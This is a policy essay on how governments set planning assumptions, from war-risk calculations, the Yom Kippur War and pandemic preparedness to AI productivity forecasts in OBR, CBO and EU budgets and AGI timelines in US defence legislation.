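If the chance of a major war is p in every year, the chance of at least one in N years is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

At 2 per cent a year, this comes to about 18 per cent in ten years and 45 per cent in thirty.

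Suppose that full preparation costs 10 per cent of one year's GDP, spread over a decade. It pays on average if the ten-year chance of war, multiplied by the loss that preparation would prevent, is more than 10 per cent of GDP. If the chance of war is 2 per cent a year, preparation must reduce the loss from a war by more than about 55 per cent of a year's GDP. This threshold changes a great deal with the chance of war.

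| Yearly chance of war | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 30 years | Loss that preparation must prevent (% of one year's GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 205 |
| 1.3% | 12% | 32% | 82 |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 55 |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 25 |

The sums leave out discounting, which would give less weight to later losses, and they count only one war. The 1.3 per cent row uses Schularick's (2024) figure for the average yearly chance of a major war within a country's own borders, from data on up to 60 countries since 1870.

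A war might not do enough damage to pass these thresholds, although critics of fixed premises tend to assume it would. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) finds that a war of average intensity is associated with a fall in output of close to 10 per cent in the country where it takes place. If output stayed 10 per cent below normal for five and a half years, the total loss would be 55 per cent of a year's GDP, and preparation would have to prevent all of it to break even at 2 per cent a year. An earlier policy brief by Federle and colleagues put the fall at 30 per cent five years after a war began, which would make the case for preparing much stronger. Neither figure counts the dead, and a government that worries about a "great war" is thinking of one worse than average.

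Preparation may also make war less likely. If preparation halved the yearly chance of war from 2 to 1 per cent without limiting the damage, the ten-year chance would fall from 18 to just under 10 per cent. Preparation would then pay for itself if a war cost more than about 115 per cent of GDP. A rival that armed in response could cancel that benefit.

Equipment can also last beyond the decade in which the government pays for it. If it protected the country for thirty years at no further cost, the 55 per cent threshold would fall to 22 per cent, although the cost of crews and maintenance would raise it again.

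The same calculation shows when disagreement about the odds matters. If preparation would prevent a loss of 100 per cent of GDP, it pays whenever the ten-year chance is above 10 per cent. A minister who puts the chance at 12 per cent and one who puts it at 40 per cent should then both vote to prepare. If preparation would prevent a loss of only 55 per cent, the threshold rises to 18 per cent and only the second minister should vote for it. A government has less need of a precise forecast when the costs of the two errors are further apart.

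### What a single premise leaves out

Officials who assume peace set the probability of war to zero in this calculation, so nothing that is useful only in war can be worth its price. Officials who assume war in a specific year set the probability to one, so any measure that would save more than it costs in that war looks worthwhile, even if the real chance of war is one in ten.

A single premise also leads planners to treat cheap and expensive precautions alike. Suppose that maintaining an idle shell factory for a decade costs 0.1 per cent of GDP and would prevent a loss of 5 per cent of GDP in a war. The factory is worth keeping if the chance of war in that decade is above 2 per cent. A government could reasonably reject full preparation and still want the factory, but "assume no major war" rules out both. Ministers can avoid this by writing exceptions into the order, as the British Cabinet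 did in 1919 when it told the services to provide for expanding their trained units.

Britain's pandemic planning shows how a reasonable forecast can become too narrow an assumption. In *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, Hallett (2024) found that the government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. The government virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. Hallett accepts that influenza was the biggest predictable risk from any pathogen and that planners had good reason to prioritise it. She criticises them for effectively excluding other diseases and for paying too little attention to measures such as a testing and tracing system that could grow quickly.

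She also argues that the enormous cost of the pandemic proves that spending on preparedness is worthwhile. The cost shows how large the loss from a pandemic can be, but whether a particular measure was worth buying in 2019 also depends on how likely a pandemic seemed then and how much the measure would have helped.

### Why a rolling assumption is more dangerous

Planners must eventually order what they need under a fixed-term assumption, but never under a rolling one taken literally. If the horizon is ten years and the risk of war is a constant 2 per cent a year, a country that follows the fixed term is unready for ten years and ready afterwards. Over thirty years, it has an 18 per cent chance of facing war unready. A country that keeps renewing the assumption has a 45 per cent chance, though it saves twenty years of spending on readiness.

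Yet the fixed term is also hard to justify if the risk is constant. Year eleven is then no more dangerous than year one, so if readiness is worth paying for in year eleven, it was worth paying for at the start. A fixed term makes more sense when planners expect a safe period to end, as they might after a war that has exhausted all sides.

Suppose the yearly risk of war is 0.5 per cent for ten years and 5 per cent after that. In year 0, the chance of war within the next ten years is 5 per cent. By year 4, the chance of war within the following ten years is 21 per cent, which is above the 18 per cent threshold in the earlier example. Planners on a fixed ten-year term would order a weapon with a six-year lead time that year, while planners on a literal rolling assumption would still be counting on ten more years of peace.

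Governments rarely take a rolling assumption quite that literally, and the damage depends on how late they drop it.

### Why premises outlive their reasons

Common assumptions settle arguments that would otherwise return with every budget. In the 1990s each of the American armed services used its own assumptions to decide what forces it needed, and GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019) found that each service's method tended to favour the forces it already preferred. Senior leaders struggled to get past debates about these assumptions, and the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had no objective way to choose between more ships and more fighter aircraft. The Pentagon therefore introduced a common set of scenarios and assumptions in 2002.

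Once departments have based their budget bids on a shared assumption, questioning it reopens every bid. A finance ministry that has won an argument about spending has little desire to repeat it, and spending departments may fear doing worse the second time. Even a compulsory review may not overcome this reluctance, since the 1928 version of the Ten Year Rule survived three annual reviews.

Replacing an assumption also takes work. Pentagon officials told GAO that the most detailed version of a single scenario took one to two years to build and approve. The office responsible stopped making these versions in 2012, and the Joint Staff stopped producing its part in 2015. In September 2018 the services were still using the old scenarios to prepare their budgets, although their officials said that many no longer reflected current objectives or enemy capabilities.

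An officer whose career depends on a squadron that exists to fight a particular kind of war has a reason to defend the assumption that such a war is coming, and so does the company with the contract to build the aircraft. Officials told GAO that the services had used their role in writing the scenarios to get their favoured forces included, and had avoided analyses that might put those forces at risk. All four services tended to assume that their units would be highly ready when a war began, even though GAO had reported in 2018 that rebuilding readiness would take four years or more. GAO's evidence on motives comes largely from interviews, but GAO also reviewed documents on the state of the scenarios.

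Psychology adds to these pressures. People tend to anchor on a first estimate, so later evidence moves them less than it should. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* cites research in which group discussion failed to remove individual biases and sometimes strengthened them, because members kept unpopular views to themselves. Hallett found that groupthink, which is roughly this effect, often undermined the advice British ministers received about pandemics. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, some former ministers, including David Cameron and George Osborne, also mentioned groupthink as part of the problem, but other senior figures did not.

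Overconfidence may be easier to correct than the institutional causes. In the survey of NATO officials, two minutes of training significantly reduced it. But such training would not help an officer who already understands the odds and expects to lose his squadron if he points them out.

### Israel before October 1973

Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry, traced the surprise to a belief it called "the conception". Military intelligence believed that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to paralyse Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt.

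The army's plans also assumed there would be time to call up the reservists Israel relied on. The director of military intelligence had assured the army that he could always give enough warning of an all-out attack for an orderly call-up. The commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise. Because the army relied completely on that promise, it had no detailed plan for regular troops to hold both fronts alone after a surprise attack.

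Israel's belief that peace would continue rested on more than air power. INSS's *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War* examines a speech that the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, gave on 17 July 1973. He cited Israel's military advantage, improving relations between Washington and Moscow, divisions among Arab states and the supposed weakness of Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat. A total war on all fronts, he said, was "not on the horizon in the near future". He also thought that Israel was well equipped until the end of the 1970s, but it needed emergency arms from the United States within days of the attack. His arguments made an Egyptian victory unlikely, but they did not rule out that Sadat might go to war for political gains without expecting to defeat Israel.

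The premise had already supported one correct forecast. In April 1973 the intelligence director, Eli Zeira, told the government that Egypt was very unlikely to open fire in May, and no attack came. Israeli leaders still expected some fighting. The Israel State Archives' *December 1972* records a meeting at which Dayan predicted that Egypt would renew hostilities early in 1973, but with local shooting along the Suez Canal rather than a full-scale war. Brookings' *Enigma* reports that King Hussein of Jordan warned the prime minister, Golda Meir, in person that war was coming.

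Israel's premise did harm by delaying the call-up of forces it already had. Unlike the British Treasury in the 1920s, the Israeli government was not using its premise mainly to shrink the armed forces. In an earlier speech, Dayan said that he did not expect renewed fighting before 1973 and that the army should hold down expenses to ease the burden on the country. But JTA's *Dayan* also reports him as saying that 82 per cent of the next year's defence budget would go towards strengthening the air force and armour.

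As Egyptian and Syrian troops gathered in unprecedented numbers, intelligence officers explained the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise. By 5 October, five of the six senior analysts who covered the two countries thought war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders who relied on their branch did not know this. In its official summary, the branch still called the probability of war "low", and even "lower than low". No other body in Israel assessed intelligence, so ministers had no rival estimate. Because these analysts disagreed with the official view, the failure does not quite fit the usual picture of groupthink.

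At about 4.30 on the morning of the attack, Zeira reported that war would begin at 18.00, but it began at about 14.00. The army had about nine and a half hours' notice and had to call up its reserves in haste.

The commission concluded that the chief of staff should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of that week and an extensive one by the morning of 5 October at the latest, even though the enemy's intentions were still unclear. This argument rests on the fact that being caught without reserves would have done far more harm than a needless call-up. If, to invent a ratio, it would have done twenty times as much harm, the army should have called up the reserves at any probability of war above 5 per cent. A probability honestly judged "low" could easily have been higher than that.

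Historians and commentators still dispute how much the conception explains. In The Wilson Quarterly (2014), the Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph blames leaders' misplaced faith in a secret intelligence-gathering system. Israel Hayom's *Not by intelligence failure alone* (2020) argues that the emphasis on intelligence let senior commanders hide how unprepared the army was in other ways. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* defends the analysts because flexible working assumptions are a normal part of making choices. The dispute is mostly about how analysts read Egypt's intentions. The army's reliance on guaranteed warning is harder to defend, because even a good estimate can be wrong and the army had no worked-out plan for that case. If Bar-Joseph is correct, his explanation helps show why commanders thought they did not need one.

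Israel was able to recover from the mistake within days because its reservists were already trained and equipped. Meir ordered full mobilisation that morning, and the reserves assembled at unprecedented speed and stopped the invasion, with heavy casualties. A navy has no similar reserve to call on if it lacks ships with a lead time of 12 years.

### The case for a common premise

The American experience of the 1990s is the best argument for making everyone plan from the same premise. Without a shared premise, each service assumed whatever future supported its bid for funding. A similar problem arose later, when the common scenarios went out of date and the services began adapting them on their own. Their assumptions became more current, but officials in the central offices told GAO that the results were no longer comparable across the department.

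Money spent preparing for an unlikely war could be used for other things. A government has to think about pandemics, floods, financial crises and several possible wars. If preparing for each of ten such dangers cost 10 per cent of a year's GDP, the total over a decade would equal a year's output. A finance minister must refuse some requests, and will look foolish if a disaster happens after the minister refused to fund preparations for it, even if the refusal was sensible.

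The minister also has reason to doubt the officials who are asking. In the NATO survey, officials were especially prone to believe false statements, and the study suggests this may contribute to exaggerated assessments of threats. A government that dropped its assumptions and followed officials' instincts instead might prepare for too many wars.

A false assumption can still be useful if correcting it would not change the decision. A navy choosing between two shipyards for the same frigate can assume ten years of peace, because the better yard will probably be the same with or without a war. That assumption is much less safe when choosing between the frigate and a hospital, because the frigate's value depends heavily on whether there will be a war. Analysts can test whether an assumption affects a decision by changing it and repeating the calculation. GAO found that the US military services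 had generally not done this for their key operational assumptions.

These arguments justify giving every department the same assumption, but the finance ministry could still share its estimate of the odds. It could tell departments to budget for ten years of peace but add that it puts the chance of war at 18 per cent. Their bids would still be comparable, and an official with a cheap precaution to propose would know it was worth proposing.

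## AI progress in budgets and economic forecasts

Finance ministries already give every department the same assumed rate of economic growth. In rich countries with slowly growing workforces, most of that growth has to come from productivity, the amount people produce per hour of work. Officials who assume a rate of productivity growth for the next ten or fifty years are therefore also assuming how much artificial intelligence will help, even if they never mention it.

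British output per hour grew by 2.3 per cent a year from 1975 to 2007 but by only 0.4 per cent a year from 2009 to 2025, according to figures in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the country's independent official forecaster. A forecaster who extends the first average implicitly assumes that AI will do about as much for growth as computers and expanding world trade did, while one who extends the second assumes that AI will do almost nothing to end the recent slowdown.

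Budgets also contain assumptions about how income will be divided between workers and companies. CBO (2026) projects that wages and salaries will stay at about 42 per cent of US output until 2036, while corporate profits fall from 11.3 to 10.0 per cent and unemployment settles at 4.2 per cent. These projections are unlikely to hold if AI replaces large numbers of workers within ten years.

### The European Union's two dates

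The European Union negotiated its current 2021–2027 budget in 2019 and 2020. Ursula von der Leyen (2025), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, argued that it was "designed for a world which no longer exists". The EU had committed 90 per cent of the money from the start, and its flexible funds came to less than 4 per cent. On a total of about €1.2 trillion, that left at most about €48 billion, or roughly €7 billion a year, for unforeseen needs.

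In her speech on 20 May 2025, von der Leyen gave AI as her first example of something planners could not foresee. She said it had been expected to approach human reasoning around 2050 and was now expected to do so in 2026. She gave no source for either date and did not say who had held the earlier expectation.

Even if an EU official did write down 2050, the date can hardly have shaped the budget. The budget ended in 2027, so a forecast of 2030 would have had the same practical effect. At most, planners assumed that human-level AI would not arrive before 2028. Her new date of 2026 mattered more because it fell within the budget period, at a point when the EU had already committed nearly all the money.

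On 10 November 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published an open letter from scientists objecting to the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). The scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, carefully examine companies' marketing claims and seek impartial scientific evidence, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* adds that the signatories believed the Commission had relied on technology executives' promotional claims. peberanek (2025) quotes a passage that describes these claims as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology".

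A week later, more than 200 scientists and scholars had signed, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025). Shrishak and Birhane think the Commission relies on American technology executives for its views on AI, even though it funds independent science through its own research programmes.

The scientists were right that a public official who gives a date should be able to say where it came from. Executives who sell AI profit when governments expect it soon. That is a reason to check their claims, but it does not make them false, and executives see new systems before outsiders do.

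Von der Leyen could have argued for flexibility without the date. In the same speech she said it was "simply impossible to determine today" where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget. If so, the EU should keep more money uncommitted whether AI approaches human reasoning in 2026, 2050 or never. A reliable date would have weakened her argument, because planners who knew the year could have allocated money in advance.

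The better objection to her argument is that the budget was less rigid in practice than one would expect from the 90 per cent figure. By her own account, over the previous five years the EU had borrowed for its members' recovery from the pandemic, turned a safety margin in the budget into an emergency fund, and paid for responses to floods, an earthquake and the invasion of Ukraine. However, she said that the EU had now reached the limits of such improvisation.

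In July 2025 the European Commission proposed a €2 trillion budget for 2028 to 2034, which Euronews (2025) described as more flexible so that the EU could cope with unforeseen crises. Von der Leyen said in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget* that the EU would have more capacity to respond while member states' contributions stayed constant. In May she had promised a single European Competitiveness Fund, with one set of rules for investments in AI, space, biotechnology and defence. Officials could then move money towards AI without setting up a new programme. She had also promised to release funds in stages as recipients met agreed objectives. Neither the single fund nor the staged payments depend on a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.

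Flexibility makes funding less certain for the people who expect to receive it. Farmers and regions get about two-thirds of EU spending, and a region building a railway over seven years needs to know that the money will still be there in year six. The proposal also requires unanimous agreement among member states and the consent of the European Parliament. Von der Leyen (2025), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the EP plenary debate*, defended the proposal in Parliament on 12 November, two days after the scientists published their letter. That debate was about the budget's architecture and governance, including who decides where uncommitted money goes.

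### What the official forecasters assume

American and British forecasters estimate how much AI will add to productivity, and so far their estimates are small. They can make these estimates without knowing when AI will match human reasoning.

CBO expects AI to raise annual productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points between 2026 and 2036, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank. That adds up to about 1 per cent over ten years, which matches a report in Fortune (2026) that CBO expects output in 2036 to be 1 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, a difference that could be worth several hundred billion dollars.

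CBO's total growth rate does not show the effect of AI, because other changes have offset it. The average of 1.8 per cent a year is much the same as in the January 2025 forecast. CBO (2026) expects the adoption of generative AI to support growth in 2027 and 2028, while lower immigration slows the growth of the workforce. Fortune reports that CBO has halved its forecast of population growth to 0.3 per cent a year and now expects 2.4 million fewer working-age Americans by 2035.

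In *Forecasting productivity* (2025), Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility assumes that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, with alternatives ranging from less than 0.1 to 0.8 points. It cites research by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, by Daron Acemoglu, and by a team at the OECD.

One common way to make such an estimate is to multiply three numbers: the share of output that comes from tasks AI could help with, the share of those tasks in which firms will actually use it, and the saving in cost where they do. With invented figures of 20, 50 and 20 per cent, the gain is:

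0.20 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.02

The gain is 2 per cent over the decade, or about 0.2 points a year. If the figures were 40, 80 and 25 per cent, the gain would be 8 per cent, or about 0.8 points a year. Economists can therefore get from the OBR's central estimate to its highest one without assuming anything very unusual about the technology. But the method counts only cheaper ways of doing existing work. It leaves out new products and faster scientific research, so it would understate the effect of an AI that delivered either on a large scale.

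The timing of AI's economic effect matters as much as its size. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reports that the OBR expects most of the effect in the second half of the decade, and a five-year budget forecast would capture little of it. In the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, overall productivity growth rises from 0.7 per cent in 2027 to 1.1 per cent in 2031, mainly because energy prices fall back.

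In its fifty-year projections, the OBR assumes that productivity will grow by an average of 1.4 per cent a year. Part of this growth comes from total factor productivity, the efficiency with which an economy combines labour and equipment. The OBR assumes that growth in total factor productivity will rise from 0.8 to 1 per cent a year over ten years, as the effect of AI grows and the effect of Brexit fades. It does not say how much of the rise comes from each.

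The OBR also publishes a scenario with faster productivity growth, partly to allow for a larger effect from AI. Productivity grows about 0.4 percentage points a year faster than in the baseline, which makes the economy almost 17 per cent larger than in the baseline by 2075–76. In the slower scenario, the weak productivity growth since 2009 continues and the economy ends up about 35 per cent smaller than in the baseline.

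CBO tested four alternative sets of economic conditions in *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026). Each one increased the total deficit for 2027 to 2036, by between $166 billion and $379 billion. Even the largest increase is under 2 per cent of the $24.4 trillion that CBO already projects. The year before, CBO had offered a more optimistic scenario, which The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) calls its "upbeat AI scenario".

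The International Monetary Fund's forecasts include a different effect of AI. In its July 2026 update, the fund expected the world economy to grow by 3.0 per cent that year. According to the OBR, the fund noted that the growth and adoption of AI had given the technology sector momentum, which partly offset the damage from higher energy prices. Building a data centre adds to output in the year of construction, even if the AI that runs in it never makes anyone more productive.

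### Why revenue may not keep up with growth

Suppose that AI raised growth by a full percentage point, from 1.8 to 2.8 per cent a year. After ten years, an economy that started at 100 would have reached 131.8 instead of 119.5:

1.028^10 ÷ 1.018^10 ≈ 1.10

The economy would be about 10 per cent larger, and so would revenue if the government still collected the same share of it. But governments tax different kinds of income at different rates. The OBR estimates that over its long-term projection the British government will collect an average of 46 per cent of wages and salaries, including social insurance contributions, and 27 per cent of profits. When £100 moves from wages to profits, the government therefore collects £19 less.

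The table below applies those British rates to the example, starting from a tax take of 38 per cent of GDP.

| Income that moves from wages to profits (% of GDP) | Total tax (% of GDP) | Revenue after ten years, compared with 1.8 per cent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.0 | 10.3% higher |
| 5 | 37.1 | 7.5% higher |
| 10 | 36.1 | 4.8% higher |
| 20 | 34.2 | 0.8% lower |

In the last row, the shift from wages to profits cancels all the extra revenue from ten years of much faster growth. The OBR has modelled a shift of that size, with wages and salaries falling from 40 to 20 per cent of GDP, but over 45 years. It placed that fall at the upper end of what economists have suggested. At that pace, about 4.4 per cent of GDP would shift from wages to profits in ten years, and the government would keep roughly three-quarters of the extra revenue.

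It is uncertain whether AI will lower the wage share. Following Acemoglu, the OBR reasons that the share tends to fall when AI replaces workers and to rise when AI creates new labour-intensive jobs. When AI helps people do their existing jobs better, wages and profits both rise, so the share could move either way. The OBR estimates that over ten years AI could replace the work of about 10 per cent of the British labour force and assist a further 30 per cent.

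Past experience supports forecasting a stable labour share of GDP. Labour income, including employers' social contributions and the earnings of the self-employed, has stayed at about 55 per cent of British GDP since the mid-1980s, even though computers changed most offices in that time. In an article published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, the economists Lukasz Drozd and Marina Tavares suggest that AI might be different because earlier inventions mostly automated work that was already heavily mechanised.

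Unemployment would affect spending as well as revenue. In the example, where the economy starts at 100 units, faster growth with no change in the wage share gives the government an extra 4.7 units of revenue. If 10 per cent of GDP moves from wages to profits because firms replace workers, the extra revenue falls to about 2.2 units. If benefits and retraining for those workers then cost 1 per cent of GDP, less than 1 unit remains. The OBR also warns that companies could book AI profits abroad or in parts of the economy that are hard to tax. Some economists have proposed higher taxes on consumption or wealth, or new taxes on the use of AI, to make up for the lost revenue.

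Economic growth also raises some public spending. If private-sector pay rises, a hospital has to pay its nurses more to keep them. Voters in a richer country tend to want better health care. The OBR's long-term baseline assumes that spending on many public services will grow in line with the economy, so a larger economy raises spending as well as revenue.

Interest is the other large cost. Faster growth usually gives firms more reasons to borrow and invest, which pushes up interest rates for the government too. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner puts the real (after-inflation) interest rate on US government debt in 2035 at 2.53 per cent with current productivity growth and 3.04 per cent with faster growth. On a debt as large as a year's GDP, that difference would eventually add about 0.5 per cent of GDP to the yearly deficit. After adding health costs, the article concludes that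 the deficit would be 7.9 per cent of GDP with faster productivity growth, instead of 7.2 per cent.

The OBR gets the opposite result for Britain over five years. Government borrowing could be £50 billion lower if productivity growth were half a percentage point higher than the OBR expects, and £40 billion higher if it were half a point lower. Part of the difference is probably that a government can hold down departments' budgets for a few years while revenue rises, but is much less likely to do so for decades.

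### The risk of missing a large change

Critics who expect transformative AI can fairly say that an extra 0.1 or 0.2 points a year is too cautious, because forecasters who publish the outcome they consider most typical leave out unlikely outcomes with very large effects. For example, if AI had a 90 per cent chance of adding 0.2 points a year and a 10 per cent chance of adding 3 points (these odds are invented), the typical outcome would be 0.2 but the average would be 0.48.

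The OBR's faster scenario does little to fill this gap. Its total boost to productivity growth, from all sources, is half the 0.8 points that the OBR attributes to AI alone in its most optimistic estimate. The OBR based the scenario on British growth in the decades before the financial crisis. It rejected the faster growth of 1946 to 1973 as a model because the country was then recovering from war and catching up with existing technology. That is a sensible reason to choose one past period over another, but a scenario modelled on any past period leaves out growth without precedent.

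Economic history also gives the forecasters a good defence. Transformative AI is usually compared to the industrial revolution, which would barely have shown in a ten-year forecast. In the OBR's figures, British output per hour hardly grew between 1761 and 1800, then grew by 0.5 per cent a year until 1830 and by 1.2 per cent a year until 1859. A finance minister in 1801 who correctly expected the steam engine to transform the economy would still have seen little extra revenue from it within a decade. AI could spread much faster than steam did because firms can rent it over the internet, but they still have to reorganise their work around it.

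The official scenarios are weakest where growth and employment interact. The OBR varies productivity in one exercise and the wage share in another, which holds GDP at its baseline level. A large change in AI would probably move productivity and the wage share together. A 2026 working paper by former CBO director Douglas Elmendorf, Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner takes a broader approach. According to The Center Square, it models the US budget under four scenarios, from broad productivity gains to major and permanent job losses.

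### Counting the growth before it arrives

The Trump administration expects the US economy to grow by 3.0 per cent a year, against CBO's 1.8, according to AEI. After ten years, the economy would be about 12 per cent larger under the administration's forecast than under CBO's. The Irish Times reports that the White House economic team believes deregulation and an "AI productivity miracle" will bring higher growth, lower inflation and falling debt. The White House bases its demands for lower interest rates partly on the same expectation, according to Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026).

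American productivity figures do not yet support that much confidence. Economists look for the effect of technology in the growth that remains after they account for extra labour and equipment. The economist Philip Luck writes in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that slower growth in labour inputs can explain all of the recent improvement in this measure. He also cites the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which estimates that the measure grew by just 0.07 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026 once the effect of working existing staff and machines harder is removed.

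British evidence is more encouraging but hard to interpret. In its October 2026 outlook, the OBR reports that output per worker in information and communication grew by 7.6 per cent a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, up from 1.3 per cent in the previous period. Professional and scientific firms also improved. But so did hotels and restaurants, where AI has probably had less effect so far, and output per worker in information and communication was already growing by 5.6 per cent a year before the pandemic. The share of businesses using AI doubled in two years but was still only 30 per cent in September 2026.

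Estimates of past productivity growth also keep changing. In September 2026 Britain's statistics office published a new way of counting hours worked, which raised estimated growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4 to 1.0 per cent a year. That revision is three times as large as the OBR's central estimate of AI's effect, 0.2 points a year. It hardly changes output per worker, which matters more for tax revenue, but it shows how difficult it would be to detect AI's effect as it happened.

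Past forecasting errors are another reason for caution. Over about ten years the OBR lowered its assumption for medium-term productivity growth from around 2.2 to 1¼ per cent because growth kept falling short of its forecasts, and it has since lowered the assumption further. Each cut makes the public finances look worse, even if nothing else changes. Before the November 2025 Budget, Thwaites and Christensen (2025), in *Trend setters*, identified the OBR's next productivity assumption as a key reason the government would probably have to raise taxes.

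Ministers therefore have a strong incentive to prefer an optimistic figure. In October 2026 the British government was on course to meet its main borrowing rule by a margin of £15 billion. If borrowing responds roughly in proportion to productivity, an extra 0.2 percentage points of annual productivity growth would be worth £16 billion to £20 billion by the end of the five-year forecast, enough to double that margin. British ministers cannot adopt the higher figure themselves, because the OBR produces the forecast. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the Treasury's long-term modelling included the effect of AI on productivity, *Fiscal Policy* (Reynolds 2025), the minister's answer, referred to the OBR's role as official forecaster. The US administration, by contrast, publishes its own growth forecast alongside CBO's.

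A government that borrows in expectation of AI-driven growth can also make that growth less likely. As the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, explains, the usual reasoning is that when more savings go into government debt, less is available for private investment, so productivity grows more slowly. AI companies need a great deal of private investment. The OBR notes that some commentators already blame competition for finance from AI projects, along with large government deficits, for this year's rise in bond yields.

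Officials who budget for growth from AI that does not arrive have to raise taxes, cut spending or borrow more, while those who leave it out receive unexpected revenue if it does arrive. This is a reason to forecast revenue cautiously, but doing so does not protect the budget against job losses. CBO's cautious growth forecast also assumes that American unemployment will settle at 4.2 per cent. If AI replaced workers quickly, the government would have to pay for benefits that CBO's baseline does not include.

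## AI timelines in security strategy, research funding and procurement

Defence ministries have more reason than budget forecasters to ask when AGI will arrive, but few governments put a date for it in their plans.

A plan's timing assumption is explicit if officials give a date or pace for some level of AI capability. It is implicit if their spending or laws make sense only on a particular view of the timing. A plan has no timing assumption if officials would do the same thing whatever the date.

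### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the leading recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan advisory body, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The commission described AGI as AI that is at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Those are two milestones, possibly years apart, and both are higher than the one Negele and colleagues use.

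The commission proposed that Congress give the executive branch money and authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the defence secretary give the industry's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence contracting, which would require suppliers to fill those orders first.

The recommendation gave no date or cost. It implied that the technology was fairly close, since there would be little point in racing for something forty years away. It also implied that China was racing, though the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission's report offered little evidence for this.

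The original Manhattan Project also began with an assumption about a rival's timeline. American and British scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near one, but the project continued.

The need for public money is a weaker argument for a government AGI project than it was for the atomic bomb. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* estimated in August 2025 that five American companies were spending the equivalent of a dozen Manhattan Projects a year on data centres. A government programme would mainly add secrecy, legal powers and priority for scarce supplies. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in March 2025 that an open bid for dominance could provoke rivals to sabotage it, so a government that assumed a race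 might help to start one.

For *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts who would build the first AI at a specified advanced level if it appeared in the United States by 2035. On average, they gave a government-led project a 34 per cent chance, with an uncertainty range of 11 to 61 per cent. They thought the most likely form was a government-led consortium, at 14 per cent, and gave nationalising a company a 4 per cent chance.

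### What American officials have said about timing

Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, told *The New York Times* in March 2025 that he expected systems that fit the term AGI within a couple of years, quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029. TIME reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected the same.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told an audience of AI researchers in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025) that the United States had perhaps "three years—or 1,000 days" before a point of no return. That period ends in February 2028 if counted from the end of May 2025, when the transcript appeared. He wanted funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project for research on making AI do what people intend. He supported a project of that size to build AGI itself only as an extraordinary measure, if private development threatened the constitutional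 order.

Trump's advisers have disagreed with such dates. In August 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong". He wrote this shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, which many people found disappointing, but one product release is weak evidence about a date several years away.

Buchanan and Beall had left government, and Krishnan was posting on social media. Their remarks were not orders, and a department could not base a budget on them.

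### What Congress enacted

Congress required the Pentagon to set up a committee to study the question. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Senate, 2025). By December, negotiators from the two chambers had renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee (DefenseScoop, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, 2025). The provision became law on 18 December 2025 as section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026.

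In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), reproduced in the law database AGORA, Congress required the defence secretary to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead it, and its members include the Pentagon's chief financial officer and the deputy heads of the armed services. It must meet at least every three months.

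Congress gave the committee several jobs:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI;
- analyse how the technology might develop "across multiple time horizons";
- assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and develop defences against their use of it;
- work out how commanders could oversee and override such systems;
- estimate the money, people and infrastructure the Pentagon would need, with measurable goals to guide its budget.

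The section gives no date for AGI and does not define it. The omission of a date is apparently deliberate, because the committee has to consider several time horizons. But the phrase about systems more advanced than any that exist works like a rolling assumption, because each new model moves the subject of the policy further away.

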